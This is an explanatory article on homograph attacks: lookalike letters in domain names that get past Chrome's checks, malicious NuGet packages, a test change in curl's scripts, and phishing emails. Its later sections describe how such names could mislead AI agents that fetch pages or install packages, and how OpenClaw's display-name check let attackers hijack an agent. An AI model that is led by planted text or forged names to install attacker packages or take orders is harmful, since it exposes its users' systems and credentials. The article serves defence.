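The exception for East Asian scripts still allows some lookalikes. Mozilla's *Address Bar Spoofing via IDN Homoraph with PunyCode bypass method* discusses the Japanese long-vowel mark ー (U+30FC), which can pass for the hyphen in "coca-cola". A script rule allows the mark alongside Latin letters, so a browser also needs a rule about where the mark may appear, and a comment there points to Chromium's spoof-checking code as a model. According to Netcraft's *Down the Hiragana Hole*, phishing sites have put the Japanese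 syllable ん (U+3093) in their addresses because it looks, at a glance, like a forward slash in Chrome's address bar.

A slash matters because it marks the end of the domain name. Whoever owns a domain can put any labels in front of it, including a famous name followed by ん (U+3093) and more text. A hurried reader who mistakes ん for a slash takes the famous name for the domain and everything after it for the page. The real domain comes later in the address, and in Netcraft's example it is a .guru name about "comprehensive protection". Step 13 does not help because it checks only the registrable part of the address, meaning the ending and the label someone paid for.

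### Whole-script lookalikes and popular names

Step 10 developed from the 2017 fix. For each of several scripts, Chrome keeps a list of letters that look like Latin ones. A label fails if all its letters are on the list for its script, unless the address's ending is in the same script or hosts many names in it. For Cyrillic, the exempt endings include .ru and .ua. Because the exemption now depends on the script, a Chinese or Greek ending should no longer protect a Cyrillic forgery.

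Chrome requires every letter to be on the list so that it doesn't convert legitimate names to Punycode. Most Russian words contain at least one letter, such as ж (U+0436) or д (U+0434), that nobody would mistake for a Latin one, and Chrome shows them as written. Short words such as сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) can consist entirely of listed letters, and would presumably appear in Punycode under .com, though not under .ru.

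Step 13 deals with names that rules about scripts cannot catch. The letter é (U+00E9) is Latin, so "googlé" is a single-script name and step 10 does not apply. Chrome removes the accents, computes the skeleton and compares it with the skeletons of popular domains. A legitimate French or Vietnamese name fails only if it matches a popular domain, but the step does not protect less popular sites. Dewes's *IDN policy bypass using ī (U+012B)* reports a working phishing page under .net whose name was "ripple" with ī in place of the i. The trick worked in both Firefox and Chromium.

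Showing Punycode is a mild defence because the page still loads, and only a reader who looks at the address will notice anything odd. Chrome therefore also interrupts some visits with a full-page warning that the user may have meant another site. According to the documentation, the warning appears when the name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or as a site the user has recently spent time on. Checking against recently used sites can protect a small bank or an employer's login page that isn't among the popular domains.

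Several exemptions keep the warning rare. Chrome does not show it for sites the user visits regularly, for domains on its list of popular sites, or in a tab where the user has already dismissed it for that site. Companies that register lookalikes of their own names can also avoid it by redirecting the accented version straight to the main site, which Chrome treats as safe. All these checks run on the user's device.

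### Browser defences in 2021

In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) tested how well such rules worked in five major browsers and two mobile ones, using versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. They treated each browser as a black box, using a program to feed it more than 9,000 test names and record how it displayed each one, rather than relying on its documentation.

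Every browser let some lookalikes through. The defences had not steadily improved, since Chrome had at some point reversed a rule and begun to show certain lookalikes in their original letters again. In a user study, the names that got past the browsers still deceived people. A report to Mozilla by researchers at the University of Illinois, where some of the team worked, gives examples of what Chrome 83 let through. They include letters from the Latin Extended-A block, such as ī (U+012B), and imitations of .gov and .mil domains.

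According to Punycoder, a website about Punycode, Chrome's checks are the most elaborate among the major browsers, but Chrome still missed a substantial fraction of the forged names in the 2021 study. Punycoder also says that Firefox applies the standard's "Highly Restrictive" level, which is close to Chrome's step 5. Many registries already refuse names that mix scripts, so a browser rule against such names blocks few additional ones. The other rules, such as the comparison with popular sites, therefore probably matter most.

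### Two letters that Chrome 154 missed

In October 2026, researchers Muscat and Briffa of Have I Been Squatted, a service that looks for lookalike domains, showed that a forger could still get past both step 10 and step 13. They registered 20 demonstration domains that imitate Apple, SpaceX, Okta, Nike and other brands, and Chrome and Edge displayed the lookalike letters. The technique still worked in Chrome 154, the current version at the time. *Кириллическая «ө» и хаусанская «ƙ» научили фишеров обманывать Chrome и Edge* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives a detailed account.

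It depends on two letters. The Cyrillic ө (U+04E9), used in Mongolian, Kazakh and other languages, resembles a Latin e. The letter ƙ (U+0199), used in Hausa, is a k with a hook. The Apple forgery differs from Zheng's only in its last letter.

| | Zheng's "аррӏе" (2017) | "аррӏө" (2026) | "oƙta" (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0430, U+0440, U+0440, U+04CF, U+0435 | U+0430, U+0440, U+0440, U+04CF, U+04E9 | U+0199 for k; the rest is basic Latin |
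| Stored form | xn--80ak6aa92e | xn--80a6aa68c8d | Also begins xn-- |
| Step 5, script mixing | Passes, all Cyrillic | Passes, all Cyrillic | Passes, all Latin |
| Step 10, whole-script lookalikes | Fails, every letter is listed | Passes, U+04E9 is not listed | Passes, the name is Latin |
| Step 13, popular sites | Already in Punycode | Passes, a bar remains | Passes, a hook remains |
| Chrome 154 shows | Punycode | The letters | The letters |

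Step 10 missed the Apple forgery because the rule applies only when every letter in the name is on Chrome's list of Cyrillic lookalikes. Four of the five letters are on the list, but ө (U+04E9) is not.

Step 13, which compares a name's skeleton with those of nearly 8,500 popular sites, then failed to catch both names because neither skeleton exactly matched its target's. The skeleton of ƙ (U+0199) is a k with a separate hook mark, and the skeleton of ө (U+04E9) keeps its bar. Chrome therefore treated both names as different enough to display.

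The order of steps in Chromium's documentation would explain why the marks survive. Chrome removes accents before it computes the skeleton. Unicode can split é (U+00E9) into an e and an accent, which Chrome then removes, but it does not split ƙ (U+0199), because the hook is part of the letter. Only the lookalike data separate the hook from the k, and Chrome applies them after it has finished removing marks.

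If so, removing marks a second time would catch "oƙta" (U+0199). It would probably not catch the Apple forgery, because the Unicode name for ө (U+04E9) is "barred o", and an o without its bar still does not match the e in "apple". Chrome's developers would have to record separately that ө can pass for an e.

They could also add ө (U+04E9) to the list for step 10, but that would affect some legitimate names. The Mongolian word for "room" is өрөө. Its only other letter, р (U+0440), is already on the list, so Chrome would start to show a Mongolian hotel's address, өрөө.com, in Punycode. Changing step 13 would do less harm, because that step affects only names that resemble a popular site's.

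The full-page warning solved only part of the problem. According to Antipov, Chrome looks for exact matches and for names that differ by one substitution or a swap of two neighbouring letters. This test is broader than the one in Chromium's documentation, but more complicated forgeries, such as the Apple one, can still differ too much from the original to trigger the warning. Short names get less protection, presumably because so many legitimate four-letter names are one letter apart. "Oƙta" (U+0199) can therefore open without a warning if the user has never visited the real Okta, a login service that many companies use.

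People may still notice the false names, since anyone who looks closely can see the bar in ө (U+04E9) and the hook in ƙ (U+0199). Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable* points out that the false "apple" is not identical to the real one, and calls Chromium's rules the most advanced of their kind. Zheng's 2017 version was a perfect copy, but forgers are now limited to near copies.

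Muscat and Briffa also sent email from the 20 domains. Gmail displayed every sender's domain in its original letters, while Outlook on the web displayed Punycode. Muscat and Briffa did not test spam filters, sender reputation or link scanning, so the results show only what a recipient would see if the message arrived.

The researchers did not report widespread criminal use of the technique. In the complete list of .com domains, they found 161,894 pairs in which an internationalized domain name (IDN) looks like an ordinary ASCII name. Such a pair may be a forgery, but may also be a company's own precaution, the correctly accented spelling of a name, or two unrelated words.

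They advise companies to register the most dangerous lookalikes, watch for new domains that begin with xn--, and turn on impersonation protection in email systems. They also recommend passkeys, which are login credentials tied to the exact domain, so they do not work on a lookalike.

### Deception without a swapped letter

All of Chrome's rules examine the characters in a name. Miao, Li and colleagues, in *BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, looked for deceptive addresses that exploit other parts of the system. They describe five kinds:

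- punctuation that looks like the dot between labels, so that the reader misjudges where the domain begins
- pairs of ASCII letters that run together into another letter, such as r (U+0072) and n (U+006E) for m (U+006D)
- invisible control characters that change how the rest of the name appears
- domain endings in right-to-left scripts, which can reverse the order in which the parts appear on screen
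- ASCII names that begin with Punycode's own prefix, so that a real-looking name follows the xn--

They tested 26 browsers and 12 social apps, and counted a product as vulnerable if it opened the address without an explicit warning, such as a switch to Punycode. By that measure, all 26 browsers were vulnerable to the letter pairs and 21 to the right-to-left endings. Nine of the 12 apps opened the addresses without a warning. Several mobile browsers hid the address bar, so users would not have seen a Punycode address anyway.

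The measure is generous. A name made of ASCII letters has no Punycode form, so a browser could pass the letter-pair test only by interrupting the visit. Chrome can interrupt visits to some of these names, because "rnicrosoft", with r (U+0072) and n (U+006E), has the same skeleton as "microsoft". Chrome's result may therefore depend on which names the researchers tried.

Their findings about registration are harder to dismiss. Registrars generally blocked names that mixed scripts but not the ASCII letter pairs. Of 34 services that offer subdomains, 29 did not check the requested labels at all. This weakens Mozilla's case for leaving lookalikes to the registries, because a registry approves only the domain someone buys, not the labels the owner later adds in front of it.

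### When a tool opens the page

Chrome's rules govern what a person sees in the address bar. An agent often opens a page with a simpler tool that downloads the text and passes it to the language model, with no address bar or full-page warning. Unless the tool's developers have added their own check, it will fetch the false "apple" ending in ө (U+04E9), and even Zheng's 2017 version, as it would the real site.

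Miao and colleagues also tested 13 language models that could read the web, including ChatGPT, and all of them retrieved content from the deceptive addresses. OpenAI acknowledged that the finding was relevant to browsing through a language model. The test shows that a safeguard was missing. It doesn't show that the models misidentified the false site as the real one, because a fetching tool is designed to open the address it receives. The researchers worry that a model may then treat the page as trustworthy and repeat its contents in an answer. The user could then read a false bank notice in the assistant's words, perhaps without seeing the address it came from.

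An agent that operates a full copy of Chrome is better protected. If it works from screenshots, it sees the same address bar as a person would, with Punycode wherever the rules require it, and a full-page warning would stop it too. However, Chrome decides whether to show that warning partly from the user's browsing history. An agent that starts each task with a fresh browser has no history, so Chrome can only compare the address with the 500 most popular domains, as it would for the user who had never visited Okta.

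Miao and colleagues recommend checking addresses in the software that fetches pages, instead of retraining the models. Developers could reuse much of Chrome's logic there, but Chrome can show a doubtful name in Punycode and leave the decision to the reader, while a fetching tool has to open the page, refuse or ask. If the tool refused every name that Chrome shows in Punycode, it would also block legitimate sites with names such as сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) under .com.

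## Lookalike package names and links in source code

Most software contains packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. A false package name can do more harm than a false web address, because the package's code runs on the programmer's computer and often goes into the finished product. The programs that download packages generally have nothing like Chrome's switch to Punycode, so protection depends largely on which names the registry accepts.

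### The false Guna package

NuGet is the main package registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. One popular package there, Guna.UI2.WinForms, helps programmers build windows and buttons for desktop programs. In July 2024 the security company ReversingLabs reported an imitation called "Gսոa.UI3.Wіnfօrms". In *Malicious NuGet campaign uses homoglyphs and IL weaving to fool devs*, Zanki identifies four non-Latin letters in the name.

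| Letter a person sees | Latin code point | Code point in the forgery | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| u in "Guna" | U+0075 | U+057D | Armenian |
| n in "Guna" | U+006E | U+0578 | Armenian |
| i in "Winforms" | U+0069 | U+0456 | Cyrillic |
| o in "Winforms" | U+006F | U+0585 | Armenian |

The two names are visibly different. The genuine package has a 2 where the forgery has a 3, and a capital F in "WinForms". A programmer could still easily mistake the forgery for the next version of the same library.

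The library's makers had reserved the prefix "Guna". Microsoft's *Package ID prefix reservation* explains that the owner of a group of packages can reserve the beginning of their names. The registry's website, nuget.org, then rejects any new package whose name begins the same way, unless that owner submits it. The rule did not apply to the forgery because its second character is U+057D instead of U+0075, and any one substitution in the first four letters would have had the same effect.

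Packages under a reserved prefix also have a visual mark, which the forgery would have lacked. But many legitimate packages have no reserved prefix, so users can easily overlook a missing mark. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, the mark appears only if the user has selected a single package source.

The attackers took the genuine library's compiled code and inserted a short routine that runs before anything else in the file, a technique called IL weaving. The routine fetched a script from the attackers' server, and the script led to the installation of SeroXen, which The Hacker News (2024) describes as an off-the-shelf remote access trojan. Such a program lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. ReversingLabs found that the two packages otherwise had much the same contents, so the false library presumably worked as expected, an advantage it shared with the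 bank relay that Gabrilovich and Gontmakher imagined in 2001.

The campaign began in August 2023. By that October, ReversingLabs had counted more than 700 malicious packages, most of them crude. The later phase, with the altered libraries, consisted of about 60 packages in 290 versions. Of the 56 distinct names Zanki lists from it, at least three contain letters from another script: the one above, "Gunа.GUI" with Cyrillic а (U+0430), and "C1.Wіn" with Cyrillic і (U+0456). Two more, "psbuiId" and "PubIishIgnore", have a capital I (U+0049) in place of an l (U+006C).

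Nearly all the rest are misspellings such as "Binance.Libary", familiar names with a word added such as "AvalonEdit.Net", or generic words such as "Mail". This fits the Unicode Consortium's view that most online fraud relies on plainly misleading names. But none of these methods could have given the attackers a name that seemed to begin with a word someone else had reserved.

### Removal and return

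ReversingLabs reported all the packages it had identified, and NuGet removed them, but other forgers later used the same trick. On October 16, 2025, somebody uploaded "Netherеum.All", an imitation of Nethereum, a library for programs that use the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to The Hacker News (2025), the last e was Cyrillic (U+0435), and the package stole the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets. NuGet removed it after four days. According to Hackread's *14 Malicious NuGet Packages Found Stealing Crypto Wallets and Ad Data*, it was part of a wider campaign that began in July 2025 and also used faked download counts, which programmers often take as a sign that a package is safe.

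Security databases record such names so that scanning tools can block them. GCVE's *mal-2025-191611* (2025) writes this one as "nether\u0435um.all", which makes the odd letter visible and gives a scanner an exact string to match. An exact match is also the weakness of such a list. "Nethereum" contains three e's, and a forger can replace any one, two or all three of them, which gives

2³ − 1 = 7

false spellings using this one Cyrillic letter. Blocking one leaves six. All seven have the same skeleton, so a registry that compared skeletons would catch them together.

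Comparing whole names would not be enough, though. The skeleton of "Netherеum.All" (U+0435) does not match that of "Nethereum" because of the added ".All", and the false Guna package's name differs from the real one by a digit. NuGet could instead compute the skeleton of each reserved prefix and check whether a new name's skeleton begins with it. The false "Guna" would then have matched the reserved one, and NuGet already has the list of reserved prefixes.

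### What NuGet's rules allow

Microsoft's *nuspec reference* requires package names to be unique regardless of capitals and to contain no spaces or characters that are "not valid for a URL". It does not mention ASCII. The URL rule could be read as banning the Cyrillic е (U+0435), which a web address can contain only in encoded form (%D0%B5), or as allowing it as long as software encodes it.

Package servers differ on whether names may contain non-ASCII letters. In *Special characters in nuget name*, a forum thread about the package server ProGet, a Swedish team reports that it could upload packages with å, ä and ö in their names but could not install them, although its old NuGet server had handled them. The reply was that the team was "simply producing invalid packages". The registry at nuget.org is evidently less strict, since it accepted the Armenian and Cyrillic letters.

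So does the program that installs packages. Its source file *PackageIdValidator.cs* checks each name against this pattern:

`^\w+([.-]\w+)*\z`

In .NET, `\w` matches any "word character", including the letters of every script. The pattern therefore accepts any run of letters and digits, followed by further runs separated by single dots or hyphens. "Gսոa.UI3.Wіnfօrms" (U+057D, U+0578, U+0456, U+0585) passes because it consists of three such runs separated by dots.

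The same file contains a stricter check that allows only ASCII letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, but it runs only when another part of the program enables it. A second file with the same name, which checks names while the program works with a registry, uses the looser version.

Recent releases check package names for malformed IDs, but a name with Armenian letters is valid under the looser pattern. Microsoft lists "package ID validation during restore" among the changes in NuGet 7.0, and says that .NET 10 stops with an error if a name is not in the correct format when the program builds a web address from it. nuget.org has separate rules for uploads, which could be stricter than the installing program's, but in October 2025 they still let in a Cyrillic е (U+0435).

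### PyPI, npm and crates.io

The main registries for Python, JavaScript and Rust allow only ASCII in new names, so none of them would have accepted the false Guna or Nethereum package. They differ in how they treat lookalikes within ASCII.

| Registry | Letters allowed in a new name | Similar ASCII names that the registry refuses |
|---|---|---|
| NuGet (.NET) | Any script, on the evidence above | Names that differ only in capitals |
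| PyPI (Python) | ASCII | Names that differ only in capitals, in punctuation, or in swaps among 1, l and i or between 0 and o |
| npm (JavaScript) | Lowercase ASCII | Names that differ only in punctuation |
| crates.io (Rust) | ASCII | Names that differ only in capitals or in hyphen against underscore |

PyPI has the broadest rule. To compare two names, it removes dots, hyphens and underscores, changes every l and i to 1 and every o to 0, and rejects the new name if the results match. Once somebody has registered "paypal", nobody else can register "paypa1", with the digit 1 (U+0031), or "paypaI", with a capital I (U+0049). The rule also produces some false positives. "Mail" and "mall" both become "ma11", so whoever comes second has to choose another name, even if the packages are unrelated.

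The capital I trick also fails on npm, because new names cannot contain capitals. The digit 1 still works there as a substitute for l. Both tricks get past the crates.io rule in the table, and no registry in the table has a rule against using r (U+0072) and n (U+006E) together in place of m (U+006D).

PyPI's developers once considered a less strict rule about scripts. Stufft (2013), in *Proposal*, quotes another developer, Daniel Holth, who suggested that the registry follow the Unicode Consortium's list of recommended scripts and require every package name to have a different skeleton. This would have let Russian and Greek developers use their own alphabets, but it would not have blocked a name like that of the false Guna package, which was not meant to match any existing name exactly.

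### What an ASCII rule costs

An ASCII-only rule for package names is easy for a registry to maintain. It needs no lookalike data or list of protected names, and it doesn't have to be updated when the Unicode Consortium revises its files. But it prevents developers who write in other scripts from using those scripts in package names.

The Swedish team's difficulty shows one drawback of an ASCII rule. NuGet package names usually follow the names used in the code, which .NET allows in any script. A company whose software has a Swedish name with a non-ASCII letter would have to spell the package differently from the code inside it. Russian and Japanese developers would have to transliterate their names, and there is rarely only one way to do that. The Japanese word for "newspaper" can be "shinbun" or "shimbun", so a developer who registers one spelling leaves the other available to someone else.

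Some arguments for restricting package names to ASCII have nothing to do with fraud. In a discussion among developers of Guix, another package manager, Kaelyn (2023), in *Relaxing the restrictions for store item names*, worried that some names could become impossible to type, because a user who sees an "a" would have to guess whether it was Latin (U+0061) or Cyrillic (U+0430). *Can package names contain non-ASCII characters?* discusses the rules for Julia, a programming language whose users often write mathematical symbols in their code. Julia's main registry accepts a package automatically only if it meets certain guidelines, but these are recommendations and not "hard requirements". A registry with such rules can let a person consider an unusual name before rejecting it.

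A registry could also apply the Unicode standard's script test to each part of a name between the dots. The Swedish names would pass, since å, ä and ö are Latin letters. So would a Russian company's name followed by ".Client", because each part uses one script. All four forgeries described above would fail:

- "Gսոa" (U+057D, U+0578) mixes Latin and Armenian.
- "Gunа" (U+0430), "Wіn" (U+0456) and "Netherеum" (U+0435) mix Latin and Cyrillic.

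This rule would still allow a part written wholly in Cyrillic, such as сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440), and a registry would need a skeleton comparison to catch that. The rule would probably produce few false positives, though a name that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters in one word for effect would have to change.

Rules about package names don't apply to the code inside a package. In December 2025 the security company Socket described Tracer.Fody.NLog, a malicious NuGet package whose name was entirely ASCII. The publisher's account name, "csnemess", was one letter longer than the genuine developer's. The lookalike letters were in the compiled code, in names such as "Guаrd" with a Cyrillic а (U+0430). They could help the package look genuine to someone inspecting it by hand.

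### One changed letter in curl's scripts

curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and its source code is public. Anyone can propose a change through GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. James Fuller, a regular contributor, proposed a cleanup of a set of scripts and, in one web address among them, replaced an ASCII letter with a lookalike. No reviewer noticed and none of the project's automated tests objected. Fuller revealed the swap later, in a presentation.

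Stenberg, the project's lead developer, describes the episode in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025). Heise called it an attack in the headline *New attack scam on GitHub and Co*, but Fuller meant it as a lesson and harmed nobody.

GitHub displays a proposed change as a diff, which sets the old lines beside the new ones and highlights the differences. To show the problem reviewers had faced, Stenberg made a similar change, replacing a Latin g (U+0067) with the Armenian letter ց (U+0581). GitHub highlighted the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked the same, so a reviewer couldn't tell what was different.

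That might still raise suspicion if the proposal changed only that line. Stenberg points out that a competent attacker would make the swap alongside a real and expected fix, so the reviewer would expect the line to be highlighted and have a good explanation for it. Fuller's cleanup provided this kind of cover.

The damage a changed letter can do depends on where it is in the address. A changed letter in the domain name sends the program to a different domain, which the attacker must first be able to register. One reader of Stenberg's post thought nobody could register such a name, but another replied that only some registries forbid it. If the changed letter comes after the domain name, the address points to a different page on the same site, which helps an attacker only where outsiders can create pages. The worst case is an address in a script that downloads a program and runs it.

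Gitea, an alternative to GitHub, already showed a warning on the line when another developer, Viktor Szakats, tried the same thing there. GitHub had introduced a warning two weeks earlier, but only for hidden characters, and ց (U+0581) is visible. When Stenberg raised the problem with people at GitHub, they barely responded. On May 16, 2025, the day the post appeared, GitHub replied that it had opened an internal security issue and was working on a fix.

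### The check that curl added

Rather than wait for GitHub, the curl developers added an automated job that scans every file in the project and fails if it finds a non-ASCII character where the project does not allow one. A failed job appears in red beside the proposed change.

The test is simple because most text files use UTF-8. This encoding stores each ASCII character as one byte with a value below 128, and every other character as two or more bytes, each 128 or above.

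| | Latin g | Armenian ց |
|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+0067 | U+0581 |
| Bytes in the file (hexadecimal) | 67 | D6 81 |
| Bytes in decimal | 103 | 214, 129 |
| Result in an ordinary curl file | Passes | Fails |

The job doesn't need a rule that ց looks like g. It would also stop a Cyrillic а (U+0430), an invisible space or a Chinese character.

The developers make exceptions for a small set of characters and for some specific files. To keep both lists short, they replaced non-ASCII characters in the project's test files with escape sequences, which spell out a character's code in ASCII so that a reader can see it. Some of the characters were there more or less by mistake, and plain ASCII worked just as well.

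A lookalike could presumably still get through in an exempt file. The job also cannot catch a forged address written entirely in ASCII, or an ordinary address that belongs to the wrong people, so curl still depends on its reviewers for those.

The rule suits curl because, as Stenberg says, most of its files were already plain ASCII. A project with comments in Russian or documentation in Japanese would have to exempt so many files that the job would protect very little. Such a project could scan only web addresses and package names, or look for words that mix scripts, as some editors and compilers do. A scan limited to addresses would have caught Fuller's change.

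### When a coding agent does the work

The people behind the false packages wanted to deceive human developers, and Fuller's change got past human reviewers. Neither case shows what a coding agent would have done, but some consequences follow from how the tools work.

A programmer who types a package's name enters Latin letters, so they get either the genuine package or an error. An agent may instead copy the name from a search result or a project's instructions into an install command. If that name contains U+057D, an Armenian letter that looks like a Latin "u", and the model reproduces it exactly, the registry delivers the attacker's package.

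A model that retypes a lookalike name might write the familiar Latin spelling instead. But often the model doesn't have to write the name. If an agent downloads a project and runs its setup script, the package manager reads the names directly from a file, with every code point unchanged. A link also stays unchanged when an agent uses a tool to copy it from one file to another. The code can then run without any person having looked at the name.

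That code may also run sooner when an agent adds the package. The false Guna library started its hidden routine when a program loaded it. A person might not use a new package until the next day, but an agent will often add it, build the project and run the tests within minutes. The attacker may then be able to reach any passwords or access keys on the agent's computer.

The person who reviews the agent's work may not notice anything either. A new package usually appears as one more line in a project file, and a reviewer on GitHub would see "Guna" in ordinary letters. The reviewer expects to see a new line highlighted, because the agent was asked to add a library. Once the reviewer approves the change, other programmers' computers will install the package listed in that file.

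Many scripts check a downloaded file against a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and stop if the two do not match. This protects against a changed link as long as the script keeps the old checksum. But an agent updating the script to a new release has to replace both the link and the checksum, and if it takes both from the same false page, the downloaded file will pass the check.

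Packages have also begun to carry text for models. In November 2026 Microsoft described a way to include agent skills, which are written guidance for models, in NuGet packages so that models have up-to-date documentation for a library. A lookalike package could include skills that give an agent false instructions, in addition to malicious code, though Microsoft's announcement does not describe anyone doing this.

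Some checks are easier for an agent than for a person. Software can read the mark that NuGet puts beside packages with a reserved prefix, which appears in search results as a property called "verified". An installation tool could stop when a name's skeleton begins with a reserved prefix but the package is not verified. It would need a way to approve exceptions, because Microsoft lets packages that existed before a reservation keep their names without the mark, and some owners open their prefix to everyone.

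Developers can also run such a test where the agent cannot skip it. curl's job checks every proposed change, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and does not depend on anyone noticing the letter. A similar job could check each newly added package against a list that the project's owners have approved. That would block the false Guna package, as well as any package that an attacker registered under a name a model had invented. The owners would have to approve each new library by hand, using a display that shows the code points.

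## Lookalike names on messages, tools and instructions

Domain and package registries give each name to one owner, so a forger who wants a famous name has to use a lookalike. Anyone can enter "PayPal" as the sender's name on an email, yet some criminals still use lookalike letters there.

### Three emails with swapped letters

Guzman (2025), in *The Ηоmоgraph Illusion*, describes three such attacks that Unit 42 found in use. (The article's own title contains a Greek Η, U+0397, and two Cyrillic о's, U+043E.)

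In the first case, the attackers shared a file through Google Drive from an account with the logo of a large American financial company and a version of its name containing homoglyphs. Unit 42 doesn't name the company or show which letters were replaced. The built-in filters didn't recognise the impersonation or class the content as malicious. Unit 42 doesn't describe how those filters work, but it explains that filters in general look for known words as sequences of code points, so an altered word doesn't match.

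The sender's address revealed the attack because it was unrelated to the company. Unit 42 lists two addresses, one of them at a domain called "processverification". The file contained a warning about "suspicious entries" and a VERIFY button that led to an outside website.

Email authentication does not catch this kind of forgery. IRONSCALES's *The Law Firm Name Looked Right Until You Checked the Unicode* describes a similar Google Drive message in the name of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, spelled with Cyrillic letters including а (U+0430) and Е (U+0415). The message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which together test whether an email comes from the domain in its sender's address, because Google had sent it from google.com. One warning sign was that replies would have gone to a domain registered that same day.

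Unit 42's second case was an email that imitated the document-signing service DocuSign and had altered words in its display name and subject. desecurity's *Homograph / Homoglyph Attacks in Phishing* gives the display name as "Сonfidеntiаl Ꭲiꮯkеt", with С (U+0421), е (U+0435), а (U+0430), Ꭲ (U+13A2) and ꮯ (U+ABAF). The subject included an altered spelling of the recipient's company name and the word "Տtаtеmеnt", with Տ (U+054F), а (U+0430) and е (U+0435). The mail platform classed the message as valid.

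Since "Confidential ticket" doesn't impersonate anyone, its letters were probably swapped to hide the words from a filter that treats them as warning signs. Unit 42 says swapped letters would hide "pаssword" (U+0430) or "սrgent" (U+057D) in the same way.

Again, the sender's address was unrelated to the service. One of the two addresses Unit 42 lists ended in "agroparistechl", which appears to be the French institute AgroParisTech with an extra l. The signing button led to a site named for search-engine services, then through a Middle Eastern municipality's website to a .ru domain. The attackers added their own test to keep out automated visitors, so a scanner that followed the link might never have reached the last page.

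The third email, from "Sρօtifу", told the recipient that a payment had failed. The name contained a Greek ρ (U+03C1), an Armenian օ (U+0585) and a Cyrillic у (U+0443). Unit 42 says these homoglyphs were in the sender's address, but the address it lists is plain ASCII, so the forged field was evidently the display name. The address had no connection with Spotify, and the payment link used a link shortener. A filter that compared the display name with a list of brands would not have found "Spotify", but Unit 42 doesn't report how any filter handled this message.

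The swapped letters look much the same as the correct ones to a person, so they mainly deceive software, although software can also detect them easily. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells a detector that raises an alert when an email's subject or body contains characters that resemble Latin letters. *Usage of homograph characters detected in an email* (2026) rates that alert only "Informational", which is understandable because, as Unit 42 acknowledges, many legitimate emails contain non-Latin letters.

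### When a swapped letter helps a forger

These cases suggest that a swapped letter helps a forger when the real name is unavailable, either because names must be unique or because a filter blocks protected ones. Otherwise, the forger can write the real name exactly, so its correct spelling is no evidence of who is speaking.

| Where the name appears | Can a stranger use the real name? | What a swapped letter gains |
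|---|---|---|
| Email display name | Yes, unless a filter blocks it | A way past the filter |
| Unique username | No | An account that looks like the real one |
| "Message from the administrator" in a document | Yes | Nothing |

*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) describes a character swap that a forger needs only when an email program checks display names. The sender chooses the display name freely and can even fill it with someone else's email address. Some programs show only the display name, so the reader sees the false address and not the real one. Others check the display name for text resembling an address and, if they find it, show the real address too. A forger can try to evade this check by replacing the @ (U+0040) with the fullwidth ＠ (U+FF20). The programs could probably prevent this by applying NFKC to the display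 name before checking it.

Veit and colleagues describe the technique but do not measure how often it succeeds. The address behind the display name is better evidence, though a forger can imitate it too, as Muscat and Briffa did with lookalike domains.

If a site requires unique usernames and already has an "administrator", a newcomer cannot take that name but may be able to register "аdministrator" with a Cyrillic а (U+0430). A skeleton comparison at registration would stop this.

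Many chat services, however, give each account a fixed ID and let its owner change the display name. An attacker can deceive software that confuses the two without using any lookalike letters, as happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat services. Its owner lists the people whose messages it may obey. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849*, versions before 2026.5.7 checked Discord users against that list by display name instead of fixed ID, so an attacker could adopt a trusted person's name and gain access to the agent. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* records the same fault for Slack and notes that the practical effect depended on how the owner had set up the agent. IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that the developers had quickly fixed the fault for Telegram, where it was first found,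 but that it remained in the Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams connections.

The forger in this attack had to spell the name correctly, because a name with one Cyrillic letter would presumably not have matched the list. A homoglyph detector would therefore have found nothing wrong with the successful attempts.

Anyone who can edit a document can begin it with "message from the administrator" in ordinary Latin letters, so the absence of lookalike letters is no reason to trust the phrase. If one does appear, it should raise suspicion, because few honest writers mix alphabets within an English word.

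### Authority from the channel

An agent works with text from several sources, including its developer's settings, its user's requests, and the pages, emails and files its tools return. The software around the model inserts each piece of text, so it can identify the source. An instruction's authority should depend on that source, not on a name in the text. If a web page contains a message under the administrator's name, the agent should treat it as web page content, even if the name is spelled correctly.

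The authority behind a message has to belong to its verified sender, not to the service that carried it. The Google Drive notification was genuine, but it showed only that some Google user had shared a file. Discord gives each account a fixed ID, but OpenClaw checked the name, which the account's owner could change.

People sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, for example when a manager asks it to carry out a colleague's memo. The authority then comes from the manager's request and should extend no further than the manager intended. If the memo is about booking rooms, a paragraph bearing the administrator's name would not entitle the agent to send out passwords. If that paragraph seems important, the agent can ask the administrator about it through an account it already knows.

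Spelling matters again when the agent acts on a name it has read. If the memo tells it to install a package or write to a supplier, the agent needs to check that name as it would any other identifier, even if it was right to trust the memo.

### Naming rules for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that lists the inputs the tool accepts. The agent's software collects the tools from all its servers, and the model picks one.

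Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules, in *Tools* (2026), tool names "should" contain only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and "should" be unique within a server. In such standards "should" marks a recommendation, so the protocol requires neither ASCII nor uniqueness. A tool can also have a separate display title, to which the ASCII recommendation does not apply. The proposal behind the naming rule justifies it by easier parsing and compatibility with existing software.

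Other software may be stricter. The Model Context Protocol's official Python toolkit includes a check, documented in *tool_name_validation*, that reports whether a name follows the ASCII rule and lists warnings if it does not. According to a user's post in *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, OpenAI's interface accepts only ASCII letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. It would therefore reject a tool called "seаrch", with a Cyrillic а (U+0430), though the protocol does not forbid that name.

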